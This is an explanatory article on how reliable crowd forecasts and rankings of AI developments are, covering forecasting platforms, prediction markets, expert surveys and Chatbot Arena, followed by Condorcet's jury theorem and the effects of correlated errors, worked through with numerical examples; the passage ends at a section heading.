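# Reliability of crowd-sourced forecasts and rankings of AI developments and research priorities

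## How crowds forecast and rank AI, and what reliability means

Crowd-sourced forecasts and rankings of artificial intelligence (AI) combine many people's judgements into a single answer or ranking, called a crowd aggregate. Examples include the probability that a system will reach some test score by a given date, estimates of the year in which machines will outperform human workers, league tables of chatbots, and lists of the safety problems that most deserve funding. The contributors may be anonymous visitors to a website, traders with money at stake, or a few dozen invited specialists. How far to trust the result depends on who contributed and what kind of question they answered.

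### What people answer, and what comes out

On a forecasting platform, people give probabilities or ranges for questions that come with a written rule for deciding the answer. One such platform, Metaculus, publishes the median of its users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Once the answer is known, its administrators "resolve" the question under that rule and every forecaster gets a score. One open question is how high any AI system will score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. By late October 2026, 755 people had answered, and the published median was 96.5 per cent.

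A prediction market collects trades instead of stated probabilities. The standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance, as HR News' *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) explains. These markets are now large, though most of the money is on sport. The two leading ones, Kalshi and Polymarket, had a combined volume of $53 billion in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). One Kalshi market has nine contracts, each of which pays if a particular company's model leads the coding table of LiveBench, a public benchmark, on the morning of 31 December 2026. If a company without a contract leads, all nine pay nothing. Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents in August, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the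 Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. A panel of eight, whom the outlet describes as experts, gave Anthropic only a 35 per cent chance and put OpenAI slightly ahead.

Other organisers choose their forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, meaning people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them to forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, on a benchmark maintained by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts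 of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for members of the public.

Mass surveys go to everyone in a large group. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published AI research. Its best-known question asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 round, 1,714 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined estimate of a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047, which the researchers calculated by fitting smooth curves to the answers and combining them.

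Unlike the methods above, pairwise voting can help a user choose a chatbot today. A person picks the better of two items, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The system had collected 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted over 3 million.

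Forum upvotes are the least precise measure. When Metaculus staff analysed the platform's record on AI questions in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, readers' votes on the post came to 52. Voters had no set criterion, so some may have found the analysis correct, some may have found it useful, and others may just have been glad that somebody had done it. On Metaculus, recent upvotes help determine which questions appear at the top of the front page, so votes of this sort also influence what the crowd forecasts next.

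Finally, some surveys rate research areas. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical safety and security research on importance and tractability, and ranked 105 areas by those ratings.

### Mean, median and majority vote

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer in a list sorted from lowest to highest. For a yes-or-no question, the majority vote is the answer that more than half of the judges give. With three or more options, the usual substitute is plurality, the option with the most votes, which may receive well under half of them.

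The choice between mean and median can matter a great deal for AI forecasts. Suppose five people give the years 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2100 for some milestone. The median is 2032 and the mean is 2046. If the last person changes 2100 to 2500, the mean rises to 2126 but the median does not change. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, cite this resistance to outliers as an advantage of the median. They also interpret the median democratically, since a majority thinks it is not too high and a majority thinks it is not too low.

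They also warn that a mean makes sense only if the scale isn't arbitrary. For example, the mean of a 2-hour and an 8-hour forecast of METR's time horizon is 5 hours, but a forecaster who thinks in doublings will place the midpoint at 4 hours, one doubling away from each. Ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" have a median, which requires only an order, but they have no mean until somebody assigns them numbers.

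A less obvious problem is that combining forecasts separately for related questions can produce inconsistent results. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's own figures multiply correctly, but the medians do not. The median output per worker (€106,000) times the median number of workers (26 million) is €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Means have the same problem. A set of published medians may therefore describe a future that no single forecaster believes in, or one that is arithmetically impossible. Metaculus tells its users that, in its groups of linked questions, the medians for mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100 per cent.

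### Which questions have an answer key

The instruments cover three kinds of question. Some are about events that will be settled, such as the top ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. Some are about preferences, such as which of two answers a visitor likes better. Others call for judgements of value or promise, such as whether a given safety problem deserves money. Only answers to questions about events can be checked against an outcome. A visitor's preference for the shorter answer can't later be proved wrong. Funding a research area might produce visible results, but nobody will see what the same money would have achieved in the areas that weren't funded.

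Some forecasting questions are resolved by people's opinions. Polymarket runs a market on which company will have the "best AI model" at the end of 2026. Under the rules reproduced in Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model*, the winner is whichever company owns the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena at noon on 31 December. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the last tie-break as alphabetical order of company names. Traders can be right or wrong about the result, but the ranking that decides it comes from a preference vote. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on opinion. The institute gave its panellists a demanding definition of AGI and asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that it exists.

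Loops like these arise because a question that everybody cares about is usually too vague to settle, so question writers replace it with a narrower one that they can settle. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The question resolved clearly as No, but that didn't settle whether GPT-5 was AGI.

HLMI is also nominally an event, but the survey's respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Machines could become able to do every job without there being a particular day when someone could check that they had.

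### What "reliable" means for each

For events, reliability means accuracy and calibration. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

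The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 0.7, but 0.70 if she reports certainty, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports certainty.

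Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should occur. A crowd can have perfect calibration and still get a mediocre Brier score. If it always says 0.7 and the events happen 70 per cent of the time, its average score is the 0.21 just computed, not far from the 0.25 of somebody who knows nothing. In defending their own record, Metaculus staff argue that a score depends on how hard the questions were as well as on how good the forecasters are. Comparing two crowds therefore requires many questions that both have answered. On the LiveBench contract, the market's 0.60 for Anthropic would score 0.16 if Anthropic comes top, against about 0.42 for the panel's 0.35. If Anthropic doesn't, the market would score 0.36 and the panel about 0.12. Whichever scores better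 in January, the result will be very little evidence about which to believe next time.

Preferences and value judgements cannot be checked against an outcome. One can still ask whether repeating the exercise would give the same result, whether an interested party could manipulate that result, and whether the exercise measures what its users think it measures.

Repeatability is the oldest technical sense of "reliability", and pooling judgments improves it greatly. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts a 1924 experiment in which the psychologist Kate Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 41 per cent with the true order, while the pooled ranking reached 94 per cent. A year later Truman Kelley showed that the Spearman–Brown formula, from mental testing, accounts for the gain in reliability. If r is the correlation between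 any two judges, the pooled ranking of k judges has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is roughly how well it would correlate with the pooled ranking of another k similar judges. With r = 0.2, reliability is 0.71 for ten judges and 0.96 for a hundred.

That formula does not measure whether the judges are right. Gordon could check her crowd against a set of scales. If judges all overrate long, confident answers, they will agree with one another more, and the formula will give a higher reliability.

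Chatbot Arena offers an unusually good test of repeatability because many of its models never change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of these frozen models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose about as fast when the researchers compared each voter's own votes over time. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, though it had slipped in 2023, on far fewer votes. The 2024 votes therefore gave repeatable comparisons between models but not repeatable judgments of whether a model was good enough.

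Hiding the models' names until after the vote limits manipulation by making it harder to vote for a favourite company. In surveys, using the median gives some protection because a respondent who wants a later date gains nothing by writing 2500 instead of 2100. Dietrich and List show that many other ways of pooling answers reward strategic responses.

Whether a vote measures what it is meant to measure is the hardest of these to establish. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's crowd agreed well with expert raters, which is decent evidence that visitors aren't clicking at random but weaker evidence that the answers they prefer are true. The gap between what is measured and what is intended is wider for research priorities. IAPS describes its list as a ranking of areas by potential impact, but it collected opinions about importance and tractability, and each specialist rated only some of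 the 105 areas.

### Galton's ox

Accounts of crowd accuracy usually start with a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the worksheets to correct these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The mean guess exactly matched the true weight of 1,197 lb, and only one of the 787 competitors did as well.

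Every guess equals the true weight plus an error, so the mean guess equals the true weight plus the mean error. A guess of 1,150 lb is 47 lb too low and one of 1,240 lb is 43 lb too high, so their mean is 2 lb too low. When errors are unrelated and centred on zero, the standard deviation of their mean shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers. The Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so for 787 people the standard deviation of the mean would be 62/28, or about 2 lb. Averaging does not shrink an error that everyone shares. If a rumour had added 50 lb to every guess, a million more guessers who had heard it would not have removed that error from the mean.

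*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) treats this cancelling of errors as only one proposed explanation of crowd accuracy. There are also reasons not to read too much into the ox example. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for crowd wisdom consists of anecdotes like this one. It also points out that a median automatically beats half the crowd, however little the crowd knows. If the truth lies above the median, for example, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median.

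The ox was also well suited to a crowd estimate. Each guesser could see it directly, and some were butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living. Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, inferred that many others were not experts but admitted that he had no facts to test this. Weight has a clear meaning and can be checked with a scale. The competitors wanted the prize and, by Galton's account, no orator had tried to sway them beforehand.

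Some AI questions come fairly close to this. The top ARC-AGI-2 score at the end of the year is a number with a public record, and forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. Questions about when HLMI will arrive are far from it. No respondent has ever seen HLMI, two respondents may interpret its definition differently, and none has a record of successfully dating such things. Many of them have also read the same papers, which makes their errors much less likely to fall evenly on both sides of the truth.

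## What the mathematics requires: competence and independence

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how often the majority of a jury would reach the right verdict, assuming that jurors are competent and that their errors are independent. People are often competent on average, but their errors are almost never independent in a real crowd. Without independence, a large crowd loses much of its advantage over a small one.

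### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each judge has the same probability p, above one half, of voting correctly, and the judges err independently of one another given the correct answer. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of judges and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents this result and several later versions.

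If three independent judges are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single judge. For larger groups at the same level of competence, List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) gives 75.3 per cent for 11 voters, 92.6 per cent for 51 and 97.9 per cent for 101. If competence is only 0.51, accuracy rises slowly at first, and a majority of 1,001 voters is right just 73.7 per cent of the time. But in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) put the probability for 100,000 such voters at about 0.99999999987, and they reasonably take this figure as a sign that something is wrong with the premises.

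The law of large numbers explains the result. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, so the majority in a large group is almost always right if p is above one half and almost always wrong if p is below it. At a competence of 0.4, a single judge is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges is right 25 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

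The vote itself does not show which case applies. Goodin and a co-author point out that a 60:40 split fits an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40. If 60 per cent of a large panel expects some AI milestone by 2030, the panel could be one that is usually right about such things or one that is usually wrong. Only its record on similar questions that have already resolved can show which.

Competence also depends on how a question is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a climate panel voting on whether the global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Competent scientists would usually vote no, and they would usually be right. But if the rise does turn out to be 2.3 degrees, which is unlikely, most of them would be wrong, because their evidence fits 2.2 and 2.4 just as well. A panel voting on whether HLMI will arrive in exactly 2041 has the same problem. Its overall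 accuracy could be excellent even if it was wrong about the year HLMI arrives.

Another premise is that all judges are equally competent. Suppose an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time joins a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The vote is right if she is right and at least one colleague agrees (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or if she is wrong and both colleagues are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The total is 79 per cent, so she would do better alone. A majority of 51 people at 0.6 would beat her, but only if their errors are independent. Whether a handful of superforecasters will outperform a large public crowd therefore depends on the gap in competence and on how strongly the public's errors are correlated.

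### Several options, ratings and rankings

Many AI questions have more than two possible answers, such as which company will own the top-ranked model in December. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. Each voter need only be more likely to vote for the correct option than for any particular wrong one, and can be right less than half the time. If each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright 41 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 69 per cent with 101 and 96.5 per cent with 1,001.

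This condition is weaker than Condorcet's, but it fails if voters are more likely to choose one particular wrong option than the correct one. If each voter has a 35 per cent chance of choosing the correct option and a 40 per cent chance of choosing a particular wrong one, a large crowd will almost certainly choose that wrong option.

There is also a jury theorem for ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a result that Morreau published in 2021 for the median rating. It requires independent judges whose bias, the gap between their chances of rating too high and too low, is smaller than their chance of being exactly right. This works because the median is correct as long as fewer than half of the judges rate too high and fewer than half rate too low. If judges are exactly right 40 per cent of the time, too high 35 per cent and too low 25 per cent, the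 median will converge on the correct rating as the crowd grows. If those figures are 25, 60 and 15 per cent, it will converge on a rating that is too high. The condition is hardest to meet at the ends of the scale, because a research area that belongs in the top category can only be rated correctly or too low.

Unlike a single vote, a set of pairwise votes can produce majorities that form a cycle. Suppose 20 people compare three chatbots, A, B and C, in pairs. A beats B by 13 votes to 7, B beats C by 14 to 6, and C beats A by 11 to 9. No ranking is consistent with all three majorities.

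Condorcet resolved the cycle by treating the votes as evidence about a true order. Suppose that each vote agrees with the true order with probability p, above one half, and that the votes are independent. If a ranking agrees with k of the 60 votes, then the probability of getting exactly these votes, assuming that ranking is true, is pᵏ(1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ. This increases with k, so the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes, whatever the exact value of p. The order A, B, C agrees with 13 + 14 + 9 = 36 votes. The next best, B, C, A, agrees with 14 + 11 + 7 = 32. At p = 0.6, the votes are about five times as probable under A, B, C as under B, C, A, since (0.6/0.4)⁴ ≈ 5. The winning order places A above C even though a majority preferred C, because that majority was the narrowest of the three.

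Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this rule and calls it statistically correct. But Condorcet was, strictly speaking, wrong to argue that an option which beats every other by a majority is the one most likely to be best. In some situations Borda's rule, which counts all the pairwise votes an option wins, gives a sharper estimate of the best option. The best method for finding the whole order may therefore not be the best for finding the winner. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is best depends on the combined likelihood of every ranking with A at the top. When p is barely above one half, the votes between the other options cancel out of that sum, leaving only the number of votes A won.

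Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe the general idea, in which a correct winner or ranking exists and each vote is a noisy perception of it. This makes sense if visitors are judging which chatbot gave the correct proof. If they are saying which reply they enjoyed more, there may be no correct order to perceive. The arithmetic will still produce a ranking, but it only summarises their tastes.

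### When everyone sees the same evidence

Secret ballots and rules against conferring stop judges from influencing one another, but they do not make the judges' errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. The advisers still read the same published data. If the data make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. They may also share a false theoretical assumption. Even weather that gives them all a headache would make their errors somewhat less independent.

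Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that the opinions of competent judges should be correlated, because the same truth influences all of them, so correlation alone is not a bad sign. If one competent juror believes that the defendant is guilty, guilt is more likely, and so the next juror is more likely to believe it too. Condorcet's theorem requires only that opinions be independent given the truth, and this condition fails when the opinions share a cause other than the truth.

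Dietrich and List (2004) modelled one such cause in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In Condorcet's model the truth influences each vote directly, whereas in theirs it influences a body of evidence, which then influences the votes. If you know that the defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty", you would expect the eleventh to get it wrong too, because the evidence is probably misleading. Under Condorcet's premises, the first ten votes would not change what you expect of the eleventh.

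In this model, Dietrich and List redefine competence using an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anybody could but does not know the truth. A juror is competent if, for any body of evidence, she is more likely than not to reach the ideal observer's verdict. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches that verdict approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

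Suppose the evidence is sound with probability 0.8, and each voter is right 75 per cent of the time when it is sound and 25 per cent of the time when it is misleading. A single voter is right 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 voters is right 96.6 per cent of the time on sound evidence and 3.4 per cent on misleading evidence, or 77.9 per cent overall. The table compares these voters with equally competent voters who are fully independent.

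| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| 11 | 85.1% | 77.9% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The two columns hardly differ for three voters. Shared evidence barely reduces the accuracy of a small panel, but it eliminates nearly all the accuracy that extra members would otherwise add to a large crowd.

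Unanimity is much weaker evidence in such a crowd. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. If 11 independent voters with a competence of 0.65 all vote "guilty", the odds of guilt become (0.65/0.35)¹¹, or about 900 to 1. If the 11 voters share the evidence just described, the odds are only about 4 to 1, because their votes show little more than which way that evidence points. Dietrich and List conclude that if a court requires 95 per cent certainty and the evidence can't support it, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not justify a conviction.

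Other authors had already studied correlated votes, including cases in which jurors follow an opinion leader. They mostly found that moderate correlation slows the rate at which the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. In Dietrich and List's model, that probability never approaches certainty, however large the jury.

Forecasts of AI progress look much more like the shared-evidence case than like Condorcet's. If the evidence consists mainly of a few benchmark charts and widely read reports, additional forecasters will help to interpret it but will not make it a better guide to what happens next.

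### Why the two premises conflict

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if things do not influence one another, any correlation between them comes from common causes and disappears once those causes are held fixed. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann apply this to voting. They define a "problem" as the truth together with everything else that influences more than one vote, including the shared evidence, the fashionable theory and the weather. Holding the problem fixed restores independence between the voters' errors.

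But the competence premise then fails, because once the definition of the problem includes the evidence, some problems will be ones where all the public evidence points the wrong way. Most people may be right about most questions, but on these problems each voter's chance of being right falls below one half. If the definition leaves the evidence out, voters are plausibly competent again, but their errors are correlated. The two premises are logically compatible, since they would both hold in a world without misleading evidence, but nobody is justified in assuming both in the actual world.

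Average competence above 50 per cent does not guarantee that a majority will be more accurate than a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider voters who are right 99 per cent of the time on easy problems and 49 per cent on difficult ones, with half the problems of each type. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A majority of 1,001 is almost always right on easy problems but right only about 26 per cent of the time on difficult ones, so its overall accuracy is 63 per cent. As the crowd grows further, accuracy falls towards 50 per cent.

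To rule out such cases, they replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one that allows voters to be incompetent on some problems. A problem on which voters are right 60 per cent of the time must be at least as likely to come up as one on which they are right 40 per cent of the time, and the same must hold for 70 and 30, 51 and 49, and every other such pair that sums to 100. The jurors with shared evidence in the table satisfy this condition, since their competence is 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 0.25 with probability 0.2. The 99/49 voters violate it, because their competence is 0.49 with probability 0.5 and is never 0.51.

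Under this premise and the revised independence condition, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that each voter is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 80 per cent of the problems advisers face are easy and the rest are difficult, their collective accuracy approaches 80 per cent.

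A huge crowd is nearly certain to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the difficult ones, rather than having an 80 per cent chance of being right on each. In the shared-evidence example, the vote would split about 75 to 25 whether the majority was right or wrong, so the margin would not show when the crowd was wrong.

The revised theorem seems to describe crowds reasonably well when they answer familiar kinds of question. But applying it requires a reason to believe that easy problems outnumber those that are misleading to the same degree. A long record of resolved forecasts could provide that reason for next year's benchmark scores, but no such record exists for the arrival of HLMI.

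The Stanford Encyclopedia allows one possible exception to the ceiling, when each new judge generates new evidence, as when several doctors each run a separate test for the same virus. Even then, some peculiarity of the patient's body might spoil every test. Chatbot Arena is closer to this case than a forecasting panel is, because every visitor can bring a new prompt. But if most visitors were biased toward long answers, that bias could skew the results across prompts, much as the patient's peculiarity could spoil every test.

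### The error of an average

For numerical estimates, such as years or benchmark scores, the counterpart of competence is being unbiased, meaning right on average. If the estimates are also independent and come from the same distribution, their mean converges on the true value as their number grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the requirement of unbiasedness suspicious.

One result needs no assumptions at all. Let m be the mean of the estimates and t the truth. Each judge's error can be split into two parts:

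xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Now square both sides and average over all the judges. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(m − t)(xᵢ − m), but this averages to zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives:

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the crowd's mean forecast equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose three people forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2030, 2034 and 2044, and it arrives in 2032. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 144, which average 50.7. Their mean forecast is 2036, and the squared deviations from it are 36, 4 and 64, which average 34.7. The difference is 16, which is the squared error of the mean forecast, since 2036 is four years too late.

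Since the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals. The same goes for Brier scores when a crowd averages its probabilities. Some individuals can still beat the crowd, as two of the three forecasters above did comfortably by being only two years out. More disagreement doesn't automatically help either. If the third person had said 2060, the spread would have been much larger, but the mean would have moved to 2041, more than nine years out. More spread improves the mean only when the average squared error of the individuals rises by less than the spread does.

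The guarantee also does not extend to the median. The median resists outliers, which is a disadvantage when an outlier is right. If two people predict that a milestone will arrive in 2030, a third predicts 2036, and it arrives in 2036, the median's squared error is 36, while the individuals' squared errors average 24.

### The effective number of judgements

The decomposition applies after the fact, to one set of estimates. To know what to expect beforehand, one needs to know how the judges' errors are related. Suppose there are n judges, that each one's error averages zero over many questions with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of σ², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

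σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If k judges had independent errors of the same size, the variance of their mean would be σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This k is the effective number of judgements. With 100 judges and r = 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Four equally good judges with unrelated errors would do better on average than these hundred. Having ten times as many judges would barely raise k, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.33 here. Reducing the correlation has a far greater effect. With the same hundred judges, k is about 9 at r = 0.1 and about 50 at r = 0.01.

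Even a tiny correlation between errors matters in a big crowd. If the errors of the 787 guessers at Plymouth had been correlated at 0.01, the effective number of independent guessers would have been 89, and the standard deviation of the mean would have been nearly 7 lb instead of about 2 lb.

The formula has the same denominator as the Spearman–Brown formula, in which correlation between judges *raises* the reliability of a pooled ranking. The two are compatible because the effective number depends on the correlation between people's errors, while Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between their judgements, which can be high because everybody sees the truth. A table of survey responses shows how far people agree, but not whether they agree because they see the truth or because they make the same errors.

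Correlated errors also make a crowd look more precise than it is. An error shared by everyone does not appear in the differences between their answers, so the expected sample variance is only σ²(1 − r). An analyst who treats the answers as independent will divide this variance by n to estimate the variance of the mean. With 100 judges and r = 0.3, the resulting standard error is too small by a factor of more than six. A narrow confidence interval around the average of a large survey may therefore reflect little more than the number of respondents.

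So far the errors have averaged zero over many questions. A constant bias is worse. If every judge's error is b plus an independent part with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean is

b² + σ²/n

Only the last term depends on n. Suppose that people tend to place AI milestones five years too late and that their individual errors have a standard deviation of ten years around that. The typical error, measured as the square root of the expected squared error, is 11.2 years for one person, 7.1 for the mean of four people, 5.1 for the mean of a hundred and 5.0 for the mean of a million. Using the median instead does not help, because the bias shifts every answer by the same amount. A forecaster can measure a constant bias on resolved questions and subtract it, but this correction does not work for a shared error that changes direction from question to question.

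### What everybody already knows

Errors can be highly correlated even when every judge reasons well. Suppose each judge has one public signal, such as a well-known report on AI timelines, and one private signal, such as her own experience of training models. Each signal equals the truth t plus an error. Write e₀ for the error in the public signal and eᵢ for the error in judge i's private one, and suppose that all these errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The signals are equally good, so each judge sensibly gives them equal weight:

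xᵢ = t + ½e₀ + ½eᵢ

The mean of n such estimates is t + ½e₀ plus half the average of the private errors. As the crowd grows, the private errors cancel but the ½e₀ remains. If the report's estimate is 2040, the truth is 2030 and the private signals are right on average, the crowd's mean will approach 2035 as more people contribute.

In this example, each judge's error has a variance of ½σ², of which any two judges share ¼σ², so their errors have a correlation of one half. The effective number of judgements therefore cannot exceed 2, however many judges there are.

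Each judge is right to weight the two signals equally, because this gives the smallest expected squared error one person can achieve with two equally good signals. But the crowd's mean counts the public signal once for every person who has read it. With 99 judges there are 100 separate signals, and someone who knew all of them would give the public one a weight of 1/100, whereas the crowd's mean gives it 1/2. That person's average would have a typical error of 0.1σ, compared with about 0.5σ for the crowd's mean.

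The crowd has enough information for a much better answer, but averaging doesn't extract it. Anyone who knew the public signal and its weight could recover the average of the forecasters' private information. Here, doubling the mean of 2035 and subtracting the report's 2040 gives 2030. In practice nobody knows the weights, and much of what people consider their own view came from other shared sources. Still, several statistical corrections for shared information start from this idea.

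Nobody in the example has copied anybody else. Herding, when people move their answers towards those of others, would add to the correlation, and researchers have tried to measure by how much in experiments on social influence.

### Negative correlation and discussion

Dependence can help if judges tend to err in opposite directions, because their errors then cancel more than independent errors would. Two judges whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 count as 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 independent judges. An organiser could try to use this by pairing people whose methods fail in opposite circumstances, such as someone who extrapolates trends and someone who looks for bottlenecks.

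This works only in small groups. A variance cannot be negative, so 1 + (n − 1)r cannot be either, and the average correlation r among n judges cannot be below −1/(n − 1). That limit is −0.5 for three judges and about −0.01 for a hundred. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the intuition for yes-or-no votes. If two jurors always disagree, a third has to agree with one of them.

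Kaniovski also shows that pairwise correlation alone does not determine how accurate a majority vote is. In one family of models, positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate and negative correlation makes it more accurate, while in another family correlation has no effect. Three independent jurors who are each right 75 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 84 per cent of the time. If each pair of votes has a correlation of 0.2, the majority can be right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on how often all three jurors are wrong together.

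At the bad extreme, exactly two jurors are wrong in 30 per cent of cases and outvote the third. At the good extreme, two jurors are never wrong without the third; all three are wrong in 10 per cent of cases and only one is wrong in 45 per cent. Each juror is wrong equally often in both arrangements, but the majority is wrong less often when errors come in threes than when they come in pairs. This complication does not arise for averages of numerical estimates, because their expected squared error depends only on the variances and pairwise correlations.

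The more important reply, from Dietrich and Spiekermann, is that discussion can make a crowd more accurate even though exchanging evidence before answering usually makes people's errors more correlated. Once the definition of the problem includes whatever people heard in the discussion, their remaining errors are still independent, so the value of discussion depends on whether it turns difficult problems into easy ones. If it does, it raises the maximum accuracy the crowd can reach, which recruiting more people cannot do.

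This is true, but losing independence can still make a group of limited size less accurate. Suppose discussion raises the competence of independent voters from 0.6 to 0.8 but leaves them all with the same opinion, so that the group is only as accurate as one member. The chance that the majority is right then rises from 75 to 80 per cent in a group of 11, but falls from 98 to 80 per cent in a group of 101. If competence was initially 0.4, the majority in the group of 101 had only a 2 per cent chance of being right, so almost any discussion that raised competence to 0.8 would be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a hypothetical rise from 0.4 to 0.8 to illustrate the benefit of deliberation.

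A similar calculation works for numerical forecasts. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3 independent ones. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5, they count as 1.8. Discussion must then reduce each person's expected squared error by about two thirds for their average forecast to stay as accurate as before. Such a large reduction is unlikely among people who have all read the same reports, because they have little to tell one another. It is more plausible for a panel in which one member knows about chip supply and another has run the benchmark in question. Discussion can also spread a misleading argument or lead the group to follow a confident leader who is wrong.

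## Experiments on influence and incentives

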